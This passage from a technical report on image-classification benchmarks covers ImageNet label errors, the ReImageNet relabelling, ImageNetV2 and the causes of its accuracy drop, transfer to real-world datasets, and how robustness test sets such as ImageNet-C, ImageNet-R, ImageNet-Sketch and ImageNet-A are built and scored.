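The percentages of wrong labels leave out images without any valid label, so they are lower than Guo's. EVA-02 scores between 90.7% and 90.8% on each of these collections with the original labels, and between 91.0% and 91.4% with ReImageNet's, so the differences in accuracy don't come from easier or harder pictures. The 96.3% reflects how Shankar and colleagues made their labels. Their experts reviewed the answers of about 70 models and accepted nearly all the original labels, so the list of accepted labels already included most plausible answers. Claims that models exceed 95% on "corrected" ImageNet labels are based on this set of labels.

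### The ceiling on the original labels

ReImageNet's counts make it possible to calculate the best score that a flawless classifier could get on the original labels. Leave out the 1,886 images without a valid class. The original label is right on

28,685 + 15,279 = 43,964 images,

and 43,964 / 48,114 = 91.4%. A classifier that only names things that are in the picture can't match the other 4,150 labels, so it scores 91.4% at most.

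Even that requires luck, because the classifier would have to choose the labelled class every time on the 15,279 pictures with several valid classes and a correct label. If it chose at random among the valid classes, its score would be roughly 72%.

The figure depends on three assumptions:

- ReImageNet's labels are correct. If only the labels that are wrong by both Guo's comparisons count as errors, the ceiling rises to about 94%.
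- The scoring accepts synonyms, so that "notebook" is a correct answer for a picture with the label "laptop". Ordinary leaderboards do not accept them, which lowers the ceiling.
- The images without a valid class don't count. On the usual 50,000 images, a classifier has to answer even when no answer is right. Its best score is 87.9% if it never matches the label on those images and 91.7% if it always does.

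The record of 91.1% is within that last range, but the 93.6% reported for OmniVec2 is above it. To reach 93.6%, even a model that got every correctly labeled image right would have to reproduce about 950 of the 4,150 wrong labels.

### How EVA-02 reaches the ceiling

EVA-02 scores 91.33% on the 48,114 images, almost exactly the ceiling, but it is not a flawless classifier. By ReImageNet's labels, it is right on 96.91% of the 28,685 single-class images whose original label was correct, and on 96.68% of the 15,279 such images with several classes:

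0.9691 × 28,685 + 0.9668 × 15,279 ≈ 42,570

EVA-02's score on the original labels corresponds to about 43,940 matches. Its correct answers can't account for about 1,370 of these, which must come from images whose original label is wrong. EVA-02 therefore gave the same wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images, or a third. The true number is probably higher, because in some pictures with several classes it will have correctly named an object other than the labelled one.

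On the 625-class version, Kisel and colleagues report that EVA-02 was right on 90.13% of images by the original labels, 90.04% by the new ones, and 84.37% by both. It therefore matched the original label but not the new ones on 5.76% of the 31,250 images, or 1,800. The researchers counted any answer as correct on images without a valid class, so all 1,800 must be among the 2,972 images whose original label the annotators had rejected in favour of another class. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on 61% of those images. The same calculation gives 58% for EfficientNet-L2, another network trained on ImageNet's labels, and 38% for GPT-4o.

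EVA-02's overall score barely changed after relabelling, even though about 1,800 of its answers counted as correct only under the old labels and about 1,770 others only under the new ones.

In the finished ReImageNet, EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least 1,370 images and at most about 2,750, since it answered the other 1,400 mislabelled images correctly. It makes 4,148 errors by the new labels. Subtracting those that match the original label leaves between about 1,400 and 2,780 real errors among its 4,170 apparent ones, which is the range of a third to two thirds given at the start. If the 61% from the smaller set holds for the full one, the share of real errors is about 40%.

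### Why models give the same wrong answers

ImageNet's training and validation images were labeled in much the same way. If a search for one kind of snake returns pictures of another, the same mislabeling can occur in both sets. A network trained on those pictures learns the wrong name for the second snake, and its answer is scored as correct when the validation label has the same error.

Pictures without any valid class provide similar evidence. EVA-02's scores with and without these 1,886 pictures imply that it gave the original label for about 75% of them, and the same calculation gives about 40% for GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. Since no label is correct for these pictures, the difference suggests that EVA-02 has learned patterns in ImageNet's labeling errors. This isn't proof, because ReImageNet's annotators may have judged some borderline examples too strictly, and a model can confuse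 two similar species even if its training labels are correct.

Beyer and colleagues tested whether errors in the training labels do harm. They trained BiT-L on nine tenths of the training set, had it classify the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had classified every image. They then removed the images whose labels didn't match its predictions, about 10% of the total. A ResNet-50 trained for a long time on the cleaned set outscored one trained equally long on the full set by 1.5 points on the original validation labels and 1.7 points on the new ones. Removing those images therefore improved accuracy, at least for a network of that size.

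Training and validation labels can also conflict. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that are exact copies of training images but are labelled differently. A model that memorised the training labels would get all 797 wrong.

### Multimodal language models

Models that learned less from ImageNet's labels have more to gain from corrected ones. Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on the same 48,114 images:

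| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multimodal language models* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 |
| *Zero-shot image-text model* | | | |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 |
| *Models that use ImageNet's training labels* | | | |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 |
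| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 |

Relabelling shrinks the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 from 18.8 points to 13.7. On single-class images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 leads by 46% to 36%. The original labels had therefore made multimodal language models look worse than they are, though EVA-02 still has a large lead overall. Part of the gain may come from the relabelling process. Image-text models supplied suggestions in the first round and multimodal language models in the second, which could have nudged the annotators towards the kinds of answer such models give.

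The format of the question can matter even more than the labels. An ordinary classifier always returns one of the 1,000 classes, while a multimodal language model returns text that someone has to turn into a class. Kisel and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They gave GPT-4o 625 pictures, one per class, and scored it against the original labels:

| Choices offered to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
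|---|---|
| The original label and three random classes | 99.6% |
| The original label and three easily confused classes | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

With three random alternatives, the test is so easy that it can miss bad labels. In 36 of the pictures, the annotators had replaced the only label with a different one. GPT-4o still chose the original label nearly every time, presumably because the other three options were worse. ImageNet's first workers were in much the same position when they approved those labels. When offered both the old and the new label, GPT-4o picked the new one about half the time. Thirty-six pictures are not many, but the result is a reason not to treat every new label as settled.

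When models are offered all 1,000 classes, they sometimes give answers that are not on the list. GPT-4o did so for 5% of images, Qwen3-VL for 10% and LLaVA-OneVision, an older open model, for 27%. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text model to find the class name closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%. When they offered no list and matched the model's free answer to the closest class, accuracy reached 62.0%. This total gain of 18.6 points from changing the format was more than twice what the model gained from corrected labels.

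No format is best for every model. GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the list and 70.9% without it. Volkov and colleagues used free answers for all three multimodal language models, so GPT-5.4's 77.6% may be too low. That score also can't be compared with GPT-4o's results, which come from a different question and a different set of images.

### Whether better labels would restore the benchmark

Beyer and colleagues thought that the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness, but that ImageNet with better labels could measure progress for the foreseeable future. ReImageNet partly supports this. Its labels raise the ceiling from 91.4% to 100% in principle, while the best model, EVA-02, stays at 91.4% and so now has room to improve. The new labels also change some rankings. SigLIP 2 trails EfficientNetV2 by 0.3 points on the original labels and leads it by 0.8 on the new ones.

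EVA-02 may be closer to the ceiling than its 91.4% accuracy suggests, because many of its errors may be due to wrong labels. Only about 1,390 of its 4,148 errors are on images whose original label the annotators confirmed, where its error rate is 3.2%. The other 2,750 or so are on images whose label they changed, where its error rate is 66%. The second round of checking showed that the changed labels are also the most open to dispute.

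Labels also explain most of the cases that looked hardest, the images that every model gets wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers in a group misclassify. Among those with a definite ReImageNet annotation, 61% have a wrong original label and another 26% are correctly labelled but show several classes. Only 204 are correctly labelled pictures of a single class in which no model named anything that was there. Any one model still makes many more mistakes than that, so its improvement can still be measured with the new labels.

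ReImageNet covers only the validation set. Volkov and colleagues note that its class definitions describe the validation pictures and may not fit the training pictures. A model trained on the original labels can lose points for using a class name exactly as it was taught. Measuring how much of EVA-02's remaining error comes from this mismatch would require correcting the training labels too, and there are more than 25 times as many of them.

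Corrected labels are still better for comparing models on ImageNet, especially models that never trained on its labels. But correcting the labels doesn't change the pictures, so measuring a model's accuracy on newer photographs requires a test set that contains them.

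## Do gains on ImageNet carry over to other photographs?

Researchers tune their models using the same validation images they report scores on, so some design choices may have helped only because they suited those particular images. If so, part of the rise from 56.5% to 91% would disappear on new photographs. This problem is called adaptive overfitting, or overfitting through test-set reuse.

### ImageNetV2

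Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 photographs to check for this, a set now known as ImageNetV2. They repeated the original Flickr searches and had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each picture. They also mixed some original validation images into the grids that workers saw, so they could estimate selection frequencies for both sets.

They then chose ten new pictures per class to match the originals' selection frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. Finally, the researchers themselves checked the chosen pictures and removed incorrect ones.

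Most models lost 11 to 14 points, and the two best lost slightly less:

| Model | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, with ResNet-152 21st and AlexNet 64th on each. But the drop in accuracy was large by the standards of the field. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about what the competition winners had reached five years earlier.

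### Overfitting or a different mix of pictures

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the validation images and A(S′) its accuracy on ImageNetV2. Let A(D) and A(D′) be its accuracy on all the pictures that the old and new collection procedures could have produced. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

- A(S) − A(D) is the effect of tuning on the validation images.
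- A(D) − A(D′) is the effect of the distribution shift between the two procedures.
- A(D′) − A(S′) is chance, which with 10,000 images amounts to about one point in either direction.

The drop is therefore too large to be explained by chance. Nobody can measure A(D), so results from a single model can't separate overfitting from distribution shift, but results from a series of models can. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should lose more accuracy on new pictures than early models do.

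Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet lost slightly less on ImageNetV2. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The same comparison for CIFAR-10, which is small enough for many more groups to tune on, gave a steeper slope of 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop comes mainly from a distribution shift. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, since that would lower the whole line without changing its slope.

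They offer two possible reasons why reusing the same test images so much did so little harm. Researchers mostly build on models that beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the images from each score. The models may also be too similar for tuning to find one that suits those images but not others.

A further experiment showed how much the choice of pictures matters. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs:

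| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point gap between the easiest and hardest sets is about as large as the range of accuracies among all the tested convolutional networks that outperformed AlexNet. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, so the matched pictures should have been at least as easy, but the table shows that they were harder.

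### Noise in the matching

Engstrom and colleagues found an explanation in the noise of the workers' votes. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that came up heads all ten times. These have the same record as the trick coins, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips.

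A picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who select it as matching its label, is noisy when only ten workers vote. Flickr search results include many unclear pictures, and some of these get a high selection frequency by luck. An original ImageNet picture with the same selection frequency is more likely to be clear, because it had already passed an earlier vote. Matching new pictures to originals by selection frequency therefore gives a new set whose pictures are, on average, less clear than the originals.

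A simple model shows how the number of workers affects this. It describes the true selection frequencies of Flickr pictures by a beta distribution, a standard curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet pictures by a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β. With n workers per picture, the matched set has the distribution

n / (n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p_Flickr

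Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the model with α = β = 2. With ten workers, the matched set is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% like unfiltered Flickr results. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers removes it entirely. These shares depend on the chosen parameters and are not estimates for ImageNetV2.

To measure the real effect, the researchers had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures really were less clear. Their setup differed from that of Recht and colleagues, so they also reanalysed the earlier votes. When they matched pictures using only five workers per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

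They then estimated what the drop would have been if the two sets had been equally clear. Reweighting the ImageNetV2 results by the new selection frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes leave some noise, so they also corrected for that. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how a result changes when one worker is left out, lowered the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies lowered it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. By the last estimate, the faulty matching caused about 70% of the original drop.

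The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that later models lose less accuracy than early ones. A slope near 1 is still evidence against severe overfitting, which would push it well below 1, but the margin is too wide to rule out mild overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that bias still accounts for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Their model ignores the fact that some workers tick more pictures than others, regardless of what is shown. The original images also had to satisfy workers in both the first collection and the later experiment, while the new images only had to satisfy workers in the later one.

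Another part of the drop may come from scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that ImageNetV2 has more pictures with several valid labels than the original set, so a single-label score rejects more correct answers. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which relabelled ImageNetV2, finds that models score higher on its pictures with only one valid label. The scoring effect may overlap with the effect of unclear pictures, so the two can't simply be added.

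### Five trained people

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) asked whether people also do worse on ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers first used the answers of 72 models to list the accepted labels for about 40,000 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. EVA-02 later scored 96.3% on these lists.

After a break of about six months, these three and two colleagues trained on 3,000 other validation images. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, consulted a dog competition judge and wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart. Each of the five then labelled the same 2,000 images, half from each set and in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. Afterwards they reviewed the answers without seeing which were their own.

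The table shows the share of answers that matched any accepted label:

| Participant | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

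All five people's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point between the original images and ImageNetV2, while the models lost 5.3 to 8.4 points. High accuracy on the original images doesn't by itself explain why people held steady, since Person A did worse than AdvProp on those images but better on ImageNetV2. More training data didn't prevent the drop either, as FixRes lost accuracy despite having learned from about a billion Instagram pictures.

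The result shows that a classifier can be about equally accurate on both sets, so the models' drop in accuracy is not an unavoidable effect of worse pictures. Crowd workers found the new pictures less clear, but trained people could still identify them. A model that fails on such pictures has a weakness, even if the matching put too many of them in the test, as the correction by Engstrom and colleagues suggests.

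Different pictures were also hard for people and for models. All five people missed the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. On the 590 object classes, Person C scored above 99% on both the original images and ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1% respectively.

Five labellers can't show how robust people are in general. They co-wrote the study, had months of practice, and helped decide which answers were correct. Three had already seen the test pictures, although the other two, D and E, had equally small drops in accuracy. With 1,000 pictures from each set, the margin of error for one person's drop is about two points, so a true drop of two or three points is possible. The study also covers only one mild shift, and people might lose more accuracy on another.

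### A deliberately different dataset

ImageNetV2 has the same classes as ImageNet and pictures from the same website. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested a much larger change to find out whether researchers would have arrived at the same network designs if the field had used another benchmark.

Like ImageNet, ImageNot has 1,000 classes with about 1,000 pictures each, but it differs in most other ways. Its classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", are nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion web images with captions. A text model selected the pictures whose captions best matched each class's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

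Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers, from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, with 85% versus 57% on ImageNet and about 60% versus 40% on the noisier ImageNot.

This is strong evidence that the main design improvements of the ImageNet era did not depend on ImageNet's classes or its hand-checked labels. But the nine landmark designs differ widely in accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about models within a point of each other. It also tested designs trained anew on the new data, whereas a model already trained on ImageNet can still do badly on unfamiliar pictures.

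In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt show that models trained on ImageNet do much worse on LAIONet, a set of pictures for ImageNet's classes chosen by caption. They propose that ImageNet's workers favoured stereotypical views of each class because they looked at the pictures when choosing them, while choosing by caption leaves more room for variety. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes large drops in accuracy with stable model rankings as the general pattern for such alternatives to ImageNet.

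However, models do not rank the same way on every dataset. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen network designs from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects, but on a dataset called Powerline they tended to do worse than the others.

### Medical, satellite and wildlife images

ImageNot, like ImageNet, consists of pictures from the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) examines six tasks whose images people had collected for a practical purpose. The researchers fine-tuned 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each task. In a robustness test, by contrast, the model gets no training on the new images.

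Better ImageNet models did better overall, but most of that trend came from the weakest ones. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, little of it remained:

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
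| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about three points higher on the protein task and almost no higher on four of the others. The researchers converted each task's own measure of success to a scale from 0 to 100.

A flat line can also mean that a task is already solved. That is probably true of the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It is not true of the eye disease task, which came from a Kaggle competition whose winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, while the deeper ResNet-152 reached only 0.890 with the same changes. For this task, the training method mattered more than a newer network.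 Adding more variation in colour and geometry during training raised the score by about 0.03 by itself.

The researchers also checked whether the small number of classes could explain the weak trends. It probably doesn't, because accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy. They suspect the cause is the source of the images. An earlier study had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy did consistently better on 12 other datasets, all of which came from the web.

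The correlations are rough because they rest on fewer than 19 models in a narrow range of accuracy. They also depend on the measure, as on the melanoma task, where the trend was clearer for plain accuracy than for the competition's own measure. The study mainly compares network designs. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models, which had learned from a much broader set of web images, and a large one beat all the ImageNet-trained networks on four of the six tasks.

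*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), a newer study that includes such web-scale models, finds a similar pattern. It tested 46 models on nine ecological tasks, such as identifying plankton, individual beluga whales and dried plants. Each pretrained network was left unchanged, and only a simple classifier was trained on top. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 for all models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, though with so few models the second figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65.

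DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averages 41.7 on BioBench's ecological tasks and AIMv2 averages 36.9. BioCLIP 2, which specialises in biology, matches DINOv2's average with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%. Still, the best general model on ImageNet, SigLIP 2, also has the highest BioBench average. An ecologist who picked the ImageNet leader from this group would have chosen well, but would have had trouble ranking the rest. Fine-tuning the whole network might also change the order.

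### Household objects around the world

Ordinary objects photographed in other parts of the world can look different from ImageNet's examples. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. The people who took the pictures also labelled them, and the researchers matched those labels to ImageNet classes.

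Each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2 and about 1.4 on average for three common robustness test sets. ImageNet accuracy explained 93% of the variation in DollarStreet accuracy. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data, finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between accuracy on ImageNet and on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a good guide to which model will do better on these pictures, but the difference between models is smaller than on ImageNet.

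Average accuracy also hides differences between regions. The ResNet models that Richards and colleagues tested had an average gap of 14.5 points between the best and worst regions on DollarStreet, usually Europe and Africa, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. On GeoDE the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Across all the models, the DollarStreet gap more than tripled as ImageNet accuracy rose, because accuracy on European pictures improved almost twice as fast as on African ones. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since a model with very low accuracy in every region can't have a large gap. On GeoDE, the gap did not reliably widen or narrow as ImageNet accuracy rose. *STAMP* reports a similar pattern for income, with larger gains on pictures from richer households.

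Larger models and more training data did not close the gaps. The training data itself may be one cause. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions that mention 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large web datasets and found that some parts of the world appear far more often than others. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), test sets like DollarStreet and GeoDE often use Western categories for objects from other cultures, and some contain wrong labels. A model can then score low because the allowed labels fit the object poorly.

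An experiment by Richards and colleagues suggests that names are a large part of the problem. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and used part of DollarStreet to retrain only its last layer, which turns the network's description of a picture into a class. Accuracy on the remaining DollarStreet pictures rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Since the other layers were unchanged, they must already have been extracting most of the information needed to recognise the objects. Accuracy on GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, also rose, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and its regional gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

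## How do the main robustness test sets work, and how do current models score?

DollarStreet's household photographs differ from ImageNet's pictures in several ways at once, including the objects, the rooms and the names people use. Most robustness test sets are narrower. The five best-known ones share classes with ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it. They differ from ImageNet mainly in how the objects look.

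| Test set | Year | Images | ImageNet classes | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | 3.75 million | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather and other damage added by software |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
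| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 | 113 of its 313 | Household objects in prescribed poses and rooms |

ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift, and the other four are natural shifts.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote software that damages a picture in 15 ways, which they call corruptions:

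- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness;
- changes in contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C contains all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with each corruption applied at five strengths. The weakest versions are hardly noticeable, while the strongest can make the object very hard to see. Researchers are not allowed to train models on these corruptions, but they can use four extra ones for tuning, including speckle noise and splashes on the lens.

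Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is a model's top-1 error on corruption c at strength s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

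Brightness and JPEG compression show how this works for ResNet-50. Averaging over the five strengths gives the same ratio as summing.

| | Brightness | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's average error | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50's average error | 32.2% | 46.7% |
| Corruption error | 57 | 77 |

The average for these two corruptions is 67, so ResNet-50 appears to be about a third better than AlexNet. But ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on undamaged pictures, with a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first, so it counts only the errors that the damage adds:

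- brightness: (32.2 − 23.9) / (56.5 − 43.5) = 8.3 / 13.0, or 64%
- JPEG compression: (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5) = 22.8 / 17.2, or 133%

The published values are 62 and 132, and the small differences come from rounding. They average 97, so ResNet-50 loses almost as much accuracy as AlexNet does on these two corruptions.

Suppose a model had ResNet-50's clean error but lost exactly as many points as AlexNet under each corruption. Its error would be 23.9 + 13.0 = 36.9% for brightness and 23.9 + 17.2 = 41.1% for JPEG compression. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives 65 and 68, an average of 67. This matches ResNet-50's average corruption error, although the model's only advantage over AlexNet is that it makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures.

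Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had barely changed robustness to corruptions itself. Other designs did improve it. DenseNet-121's clean error of 25.6% is slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but it has a lower mCE of 73.4 and a lower relative mCE of 92.8. The large ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

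Relative mCE is only useful alongside the model's actual accuracy. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer has a relative mCE of zero, because its accuracy doesn't drop when the image is corrupted. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unequally, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise.

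Published results are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average error alongside the mCE and notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 19 corruptions instead of 15 and tests on random samples of 100,000 images for each corruption strength.

Software blur may also differ from the blur in real photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr. They found that performance on the synthetic blurs tracked performance on the real ones. This supports using ImageNet-C to test robustness to blur, but provides no evidence about its snow or fog.

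### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for the kinds of images those instructions excluded. They searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers then selected the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students removed wrong labels and pictures with more than one label.

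The test set covers 200 classes for which renditions are easy to find, such as strawberries. It leaves out classes that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so a mistake among the remaining classes is usually a serious one.

ImageNet-R requires a model to choose among only 200 classes, which makes the task easier than ordinary ImageNet. Its score should therefore be compared with its accuracy on ImageNet validation photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on those photographs and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a drop of 56 points. Using its usual 76.1% on all 1,000 classes as the baseline would make the drop look like only 40 points.

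A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. Of the ten models in the researchers' main comparison, one trained to resist attacks had the smallest drop, 43.5 points, because its accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen to 74.9%. It also had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R, 31.4%. The most accurate model on ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted copies of the training photographs, scored 46.8% and still scored 92.0% on ordinary photographs.

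Pretraining on ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by only about one point. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures could help more, but many of those pictures show drawings and toys, so ImageNet-R would hardly be a distribution shift for the model.

ImageNet-Sketch has 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and limited the results to black and white. They took 100 pictures per class and deleted the unsuitable ones by hand. When a class had fewer than 50 left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set contains fewer than 50,000 different drawings.

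A sketch has no colour and little surface texture, so a model has to rely on shape. AlexNet mistook a sketch of a stethoscope for a hook and one of an Afghan hound for a mop. Its top-1 accuracy on the sketches was 12.0%, and the best method that Wang and colleagues tested reached 15.0%.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, so good scores on both are not independent evidence. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch but leaves out the mirrored copies, some completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that had the wrong pictures.

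### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains ordinary, unedited photographs, filtered to keep only those that chosen models get wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this filter to remove pictures that a model can solve by a shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the green pasture behind it.

They picked 200 classes whose confusion would be a glaring error and downloaded candidates from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify wildlife photographs. The selection then had four steps:

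1. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten different crops of each picture. If either got any crop right, the picture was out.
2. A picture was also out if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, could appear at most 15 times.
4. Graduate students chose clear, correctly labelled pictures with a single class from what was left.

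The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. Filtering by the networks' answers left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these.

The images in ImageNet-A are also hard for networks that weren't used to select them. DenseNet-121, for example, scored about 2%, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on validation photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of the images correctly.

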